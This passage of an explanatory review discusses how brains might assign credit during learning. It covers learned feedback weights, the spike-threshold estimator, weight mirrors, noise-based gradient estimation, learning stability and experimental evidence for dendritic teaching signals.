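Backpropagation performed best on natural images. For the CIFAR tests, Lansdell and colleagues adapted code and a network design from *Direct Feedback Alignment with Sparse Connections for Local Learning* (Crafton, Parihar and colleagues, 2019). The network had three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 2,048 units, and feedback ran directly from the output to each layer. On CIFAR-10, learned feedback classified 74.8% of images correctly, compared with 76.9% for backpropagation and 72.4% for direct feedback alignment. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, learned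 feedback reached 48.1%, compared with 51.2% for backpropagation and 47.3% for direct feedback alignment. Learning the feedback closed about half the gap between direct feedback alignment and backpropagation on CIFAR-10, and about a fifth of it on CIFAR-100.

The control experiment helps to explain the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to backpropagation or to direct feedback alignment made almost no difference, so the noise itself was not improving accuracy. Feedback trained on exact gradients reached 75.3%. Estimating the gradients from noise lowered accuracy by only about half a point, and most of the gap came from the form of the feedback. In a deep nonlinear network, the correct relationship between output errors and an early layer's gradients changes with the input, so no single matrix can reproduce it.

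These results are from 2020 and come from small benchmarks, so we can't infer from them how the method would do on large ones. Crafton and colleagues found that direct feedback alignment trailed backpropagation by 7 points on CIFAR-10 with their convolutional network, but on ImageNet, with the larger network AlexNet, it scored 6.2% against backpropagation's 53.6%. When they took convolutional layers already trained by backpropagation and trained only the later layers with direct feedback, the ImageNet gap almost vanished (48.8% against 49.0%). The difficulty was in training the convolutional layers, and it is only mild on CIFAR. Lansdell and colleagues did not test learned feedback on ImageNet. They acknowledge that their CIFAR scores were below the state of the art and note that they left out many of the usual techniques for raising them.

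### What a brain would need

The algorithm assumes that the output layer receives its exact error. A single reward is enough for the noise estimates in step 3, but the feedback connections need to carry a separate error for each output. Some part of the brain would have to compute those errors first. This is easier to imagine when a teacher or a visible target provides the right answer than when an animal learns only that it has failed.

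The clean pass is another problem, because a brain can't easily process the same input twice with its noise switched off the first time. Lansdell and colleagues reply that subtracting the clean loss only makes the estimates less variable, so the brain could skip the subtraction or use an approximation. If the clean loss in the two-unit example is 10, the first unit's four possible estimates without the subtraction are 98, 108, −102 and −92. They still average 3, but they vary so much that the unit would need about 400 times as many trials for the same accuracy. Subtracting a rough running estimate of the usual loss would remove much of this extra variation. But the reply covers only the loss. The algorithm also uses output errors and activities from the clean pass to update its weights, and the proofs rely on those errors being free of noise.

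The method also requires each neuron to have access to its own noise. Lansdell and colleagues suggest that this noise signal might arrive through special synapses, as in birdsong, that the neuron might approximate it, or that a rule such as the threshold method might not need it. They leave two other problems open. The forward and backward passes are locked together, so a layer must wait for its error before it can learn, a delay that Jaderberg's synthetic gradients were meant to remove. The method also does not assign credit over time.

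They base their positive case on the shape of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Input from earlier stages arrives mostly near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives mostly on the apical dendrites, branches that extend towards the surface of the cortex. A cell like this could keep its teaching signal apart from the activity it passes on, and could train its forward and feedback synapses by different rules. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) simulated a network of such neurons that learned to categorise images better than a single-layer network could. Lansdell and colleagues propose adding their noise-based rule to models of this kind. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists several alternatives to separate compartments, including separate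 neurons for the two kinds of signal and circuits that predict feedback and cancel its effect on activity.

The rule also needs information about reward to reach the feedback synapses. Lansdell and colleagues therefore highlight *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites across Layers of Primary Sensory Cortex* (Lacefield, Pnevmatikakis and colleagues, 2019), which found that in mice performing a whisker task, calcium signals in apical dendrites tracked the delivery of rewards, including rewards given at random. This puts reward signals in a suitable place, but a reward signal shared by many cells does not give each cell its own error signal.

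Later evidence bears more directly on specific signals. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, trained mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen by changing the activity of two groups of four or five pyramidal cells. One group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle and the other turned it away, so the researchers knew what each cell contributed. They compared activity in the apical dendrites with activity near the cell body. As the error shrank, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group and relatively weak in the second. The opposite happened as the error grew. Activating cells that inhibit apical dendrites eliminated these signals and impaired learning. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

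This supports the idea that cortical neurons receive individual instructions, which a reward broadcast to every cell could not provide, but it does not test the claim that feedback synapses acquire their strengths from noise. The dendritic signals also followed changes in the error, whereas the feedback in the algorithm carries the error itself. Francioni and colleagues have not established where the signals come from, or how far they guide changes in synapses rather than contribute to ongoing computation.

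## What followed: a combined method and the response of other researchers

Unlike the threshold method, learned feedback relies on noise that a neuron can measure. Guerguiev and colleagues combined the two ideas by using the threshold estimator to learn feedback weights. They presented the method at ICLR in 2020, where the paper on learned feedback also appeared.

### Feedback weights from the threshold

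In the combined method, a neuron estimates the effect of its spikes on a single cell in the next layer instead of on reward. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron C, and C has a feedback synapse onto A. A spike from A changes C's activity roughly in proportion to the strength of the forward synapse, so A's causal effect on C is the feedback weight that backpropagation needs, up to a scale factor. The method estimates this effect by comparing C's activity in windows when A only just spiked with its activity in windows when A nearly spiked.

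If A drives C with strength 2 and another cell, D, with strength −1, then C's activity jumps at A's threshold and D's drops by half as much. The feedback weights settle in the ratio 2 to −1, which is the ratio required to compute A's error signal from the errors at C and D.

This avoids the original rule's difficulty with varied stimuli, because the strength of a synapse changes little from one stimulus to the next and one stored number per connection is enough. C's activity is also a less noisy outcome than reward because it reflects only the cells that connect to C. The necessary quantities are also available at the feedback synapse, which receives C's spikes and sits on the cell whose drive matters.

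Guerguiev and colleagues alternated between a spiking network and a convolutional network without spikes. In each epoch, or pass through the training images, they first ran the spiking network for 90 simulated seconds and updated the feedback weights with the threshold estimator. The convolutional network then used those weights in place of the transposed forward weights while it learned from the images. They then copied the new forward weights back into the spiking network for the next epoch.

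The feedback weights quickly came to resemble the forward ones. One measure of this was the share of feedback weights with the same sign as their forward counterparts, which is about half for random weights. Moskovitz and colleagues found that matching signs can be nearly enough on CIFAR-10. Guerguiev and colleagues also got better accuracy with the learned weights than with feedback alignment on tasks including CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They also ran tests on the house numbers of SVHN and the photographs of VOC. Their paper only plots the accuracies, so it gives no exact figure for the remaining gap to backpropagation.

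These experiments test only part of the proposal. The forward weights were learned in a network without spikes, so the results do not show that a spiking network can learn the whole task. Only the fully connected layers learned their feedback weights, although random feedback does worst in convolutional layers. The spiking phase is designed to decorrelate the neurons' activity, which makes the weights easier to estimate but removes much of the shared variation that the threshold method is meant to handle. Like other feedback methods, this one also assumes that the errors at the output have already been computed.

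In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues had proposed another way to learn matching weights, called the weight mirror. It injects independent noise into one layer and correlates it with the response of the next. If noise of +1 in A comes with a rise of 2 in C's activity, and noise of −1 with a fall of 2, the product is 2 both times. Noise from other cells averages out, and the feedback weight settles at the forward strength. Guerguiev and colleagues compared their method with weight mirrors only on how well the weights aligned, so the comparison doesn't show which would train a better network. The weight mirror requires a measurable noise signal, while the threshold method can use whatever variation brings a cell close to its threshold.

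Kording co-authored the combined method, so it doesn't count as independent adoption. Other researchers seem to have made little use of the threshold idea. The public code for Lansdell and Kording's 2023 paper has 10 stars and no forks, which is a weak sign of limited reuse. *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2020) cites both the combined method and the work on learned feedback, but as background to a different approach. More of the later research concerns noise, and some of it is directly relevant to claims by Lansdell and colleagues but doesn't cite them.

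### Noise in larger networks

In *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, Bredenberg and Savin (2023) score families of learning rules on six requirements, such as local information, realistic architecture and the ability to learn during behaviour. REINFORCE meets all of them except scaling. As a family, approximations to backpropagation, including feedback alignment and weight mirrors, meet all six, though different models satisfy different requirements. This supports the strategy of Lansdell and colleagues, who use noise only to train feedback, but leaves open how much noise-based training the feedback needs in a large network.

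Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) address that question in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*. (This is Maceo Richards; Blake Richards co-authored the combined method.) Their method also learns feedback weights from noise, but the paper cites neither Lansdell nor Guerguiev. They start from the idea that neurons do not vary independently. Activity in a large population mostly stays within a small number of shared patterns, which neuroscientists call the neural manifold. Kang and colleagues inject noise only along those patterns, so the network has far fewer directions to explore.

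They derive approximate formulas for how well the learned signal matches the true gradient after k perturbations. For ordinary noise in a layer of n neurons, the squared cosine of the angle between the two is about

k / (k + n + 1)

and for noise restricted to d shared patterns it is about

αk / (k + d + 1)

where α is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies within those patterns. Take a layer of 2,000 neurons with 50 shared patterns and α = 0.8. After 100 perturbations, ordinary noise gives a signal about 77 degrees from the gradient, and restricted noise gives one about 43 degrees away. After 100,000 perturbations the order reverses, with ordinary noise at about 8 degrees and restricted noise stuck near 27, because it never explores the rest of the gradient. Early accuracy seems to matter more, since the forward weights keep changing and the feedback has to keep up.

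The method depends on α being large. Kang and colleagues argue that it will be, because each weight update is proportional to the activity arriving at the synapse, so the weights come to respond mostly to patterns the network produces. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, the outputs did become most sensitive to changes along those patterns. The number of patterns grew slowly as the researchers widened the network over two orders of magnitude.

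On CIFAR-10, restricted noise clearly beat both ordinary noise and fixed random feedback, and came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, feedback that ran directly from the output to each layer was unstable or performed much worse, so Kang and colleagues switched to weight mirrors, which learn feedback one layer at a time. Restricted noise again beat ordinary noise but still fell short of backpropagation. Learning feedback from noise therefore looks more promising at scale than the direct feedback that Lansdell and colleagues used for natural images.

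This work also changes how serious a problem correlated noise seems to be. Kang and colleagues show that noise-based learning returns the true gradient multiplied by the covariance of the noise, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. In the earlier example, two units had slopes of 3 and 5, and fully shared noise gave both an estimate of 8. Those estimates are biased, but the direction (8, 8) is only about 14 degrees from (3, 5), so learning would still work. Multiplying by a covariance can never turn the signal more than 90 degrees from the gradient, but it can erase the signal. If the slopes were 3 and −3, shared noise would give both units an estimate of zero and they would learn nothing. Whether a brain needs the threshold method's protection against confounding therefore depends on whether its neurons tend to vary together in directions that matter for the task.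 Kang and colleagues propose that they do, but their evidence comes from artificial networks.

Other studies compare places to add the noise. Node perturbation disturbs the summed input to each neuron, while weight perturbation disturbs every synapse. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons has 100 sums but 100,000 synapses, and *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) explains why disturbing fewer quantities gives less variable estimates. Node perturbation doesn't always have this advantage, because, as *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) points out, a convolutional layer can have more activities than weights. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2021), in *Weight perturbation learning outperforms node perturbation*, also report that weight perturbation does better on many tasks that extend over time.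 Lansdell and colleagues chose node perturbation, which suits the fully connected layers with immediate errors that they mostly tested.

*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) reports that even weight perturbation can reach high accuracy with enough training, using only each synapse's own perturbation and one shared feedback signal. In networks with five hidden layers, averaging several independent estimates and lowering the learning rate kept training stable. The main obstacle on MNIST is therefore the amount of computation, but this result is far from showing that such a rule could train a large network by itself.

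### When feedback arrives too rarely

Lansdell and Kording argue for the threshold method largely on the grounds that it is unbiased. Vastola (2026), in *On the stability of learning*, shows that learning from an unbiased signal can still fail if the signal arrives too rarely. In his model, each synapse receives its gradient at random moments. When these signals are rarer, each must cause a larger change to keep the average speed of learning the same.

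For a single weight, let s be the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes as the weight changes) and ρ the average number of signals per unit of learning time. Each signal multiplies the error, which is the weight's distance from its best value, by 1 − s/ρ. With s = 1 and ρ = 2, the factor is 0.5, so each signal halves the error. With the same s and ρ = 0.4, the factor is −1.5, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing. Learning is stable only if ρ is greater than s/2. Below that limit, the average over many runs still converges to the best value, but the spread between runs grows without bound.

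Vastola found the same kind of limit in a two-layer nonlinear network. Learning went smoothly at twice the predicted minimum rate but still looked unstable at 1.2 and 1.3 times that rate. Depth made little difference in a simple linear model. Pulling weights towards zero, or letting neighbouring synapses share information, lowered the minimum rate but biased the final weights.

This matters for the threshold rule because a neuron updates its estimates only when its drive comes close to threshold. A neuron whose drive rarely does so could compensate with larger steps, but steps that are too large make learning unstable. Lansdell and Kording's simulations use small steps, which avoid the instability but slow learning. The simulations of learned feedback by Lansdell and colleagues avoid it by assuming that every neuron receives an error on every example.

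### Whether the brain follows gradients

Both proposals assume that a brain benefits from estimating gradients. Guerguiev and colleagues argue in their introduction, as Richards and Kording did again in 2023, that if an animal improves at a task through small synaptic changes, those changes must on average correlate with the gradient of some loss.

Bredenberg and Savin set out the simple mathematics behind this. For a small update, the change in loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of each slope times the change in that weight, so the loss falls only if this sum is negative. Suppose two weights have slopes of 3 and 1, and a learning rule changes them by −0.01 and +0.02. The loss changes by 3 × (−0.01) + 1 × 0.02 = −0.01, so performance improves even though the second weight moved the wrong way. This update is about 82 degrees from the direction of steepest descent.

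The argument is hard to dispute, but it requires very little. Almost half of all possible directions would satisfy it, and a brain could move in one of them without any mechanism that estimates a gradient. The argument also does not specify the loss. Bredenberg and Savin show that an update that reduces one loss also reduces infinitely many others, so evidence of improvement would not reveal which loss a circuit is minimising, if any. They mention Hopfield networks, a classic model of associative memory, as a case where learning is useful because it creates stable patterns in a circuit rather than because it directly minimises a loss.

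Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar give an example of effective feedback that does not copy the gradient. Their networks learn with a local rule that strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides are active, with a correction that stops it from growing indefinitely. Fixed feedback connections from the output alter the activity in earlier layers, which affects how the local rule changes the synapses. An outer process simulates many lifetimes of learning and adjusts the feedback weights, the initial forward weights and the plasticity of each synapse so that a lifetime ends with good performance.

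In the table, "in sequence" means the network received all the examples of one function or category before those of the next. The regression task was to learn ten sine waves. The comparison network used gradients during its lifetime and went through a similar outer process. The regression figures for the learned feedback and gradient methods come from the better of the versions tested.

| Task (lower is better) | Only output layer learns | Learned feedback | Gradients |
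|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, mixed order (squared error) | 0.050 | 0.00051 | 0.00057 |
| Regression, in sequence (squared error) | 0.035 | 0.0016 | 0.069 |
| Handwritten characters, mixed order (% error) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Handwritten characters, in sequence (% error) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Natural images, mixed order (% error) | 48.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

The largest difference came when the network learned the sine waves in sequence. Gradient updates for a new wave disrupted what the network had learned about earlier ones much more than the feedback updates did. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar found that the feedback updates often matched the gradient only weakly, and in some layers went against it.

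This weakens the inference that a network that improves has a mechanism for estimating gradients, though it doesn't contradict the mathematical argument. A layer can move against its own gradient while the network as a whole improves, and a step that looks wrong for the current example can protect performance on earlier ones. A brain that must keep old skills might do better with feedback that differs from the gradient of its current task. Lansdell and colleagues, however, judge their learned feedback partly by how closely it matches that gradient.

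In the published reviews of *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity*, one reviewer objected that the tasks were too narrow to support a general comparison with gradient descent, and that only the top two or three layers of up to nine changed during a lifetime. Another pointed out that the outer process itself uses backpropagation, which moves the credit assignment problem to another stage instead of solving it. Evolution might serve as the outer process, but Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar acknowledge that a genome could hardly specify connections so precisely. Their result shows that good feedback can differ from the gradient, but it doesn't provide a competing account of how an animal could acquire such feedback within its lifetime.

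### Evidence about teaching signals

Experiments have confirmed few theories of this kind. When Bredenberg and Savin reviewed the field in 2023, they found partial support only in specific settings, such as fear conditioning in sea slugs and reward-based learning in songbirds and in the auditory cortex of mice. The clearest candidate for a detailed error signal was in the cerebellum, where fibres from the brainstem may carry information about movement errors. In the cortex and hippocampus, they found evidence that inputs to apical dendrites can trigger plasticity. They also found evidence that these inputs change with experience, which favours learned feedback over fixed random feedback. But they found no evidence that the inputs carried error or reward signals for learning.

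The experiment by Francioni and colleagues, in which mice controlled a pattern on a screen with two small groups of neurons, has since supplied some evidence. It is mainly relevant to learned feedback and the combined method, which both need signals that differ from cell to cell. The original threshold rule needs only a shared reward, so it does not predict the opposite dendritic signals observed in the two groups. The result is still compatible with that rule, because a neuron could use a shared reward alongside more specific signals.

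Other findings are harder to explain with learned feedback. Animals can learn to raise or lower the firing of a single neuron that an experimenter has chosen arbitrarily and linked to a reward. Bredenberg and Savin see this as a challenge for models that fix a network's output cells in advance and send errors back from them, as the algorithm of Lansdell and colleagues does. The threshold rule handles this case because any neuron whose spikes cause reward can learn that they do. But reward signals may be more complicated than the rule assumes. Cells that release acetylcholine in the auditory cortex respond to both reward and attention, and their responses change as the animal learns.

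Brain-computer interfaces could also help distinguish the two proposals, because the experimenter decides how each recorded neuron affects the outcome and so knows the true gradient. *Distinguishing learning rules with brain machine interfaces*, a simulation study from 2022, derives a measure for telling learning rules apart from changes in neural activity during learning. Reward-based learning tends to follow the true gradient on average, whereas learning that relies on an internal model of each neuron's contribution is biased in a consistent direction wherever that model is inaccurate. The threshold rule is a kind of reward-based learning, and feedback weights act as an internal model. The difference would be easiest to detect early in training on a new interface, before the feedback has adapted.
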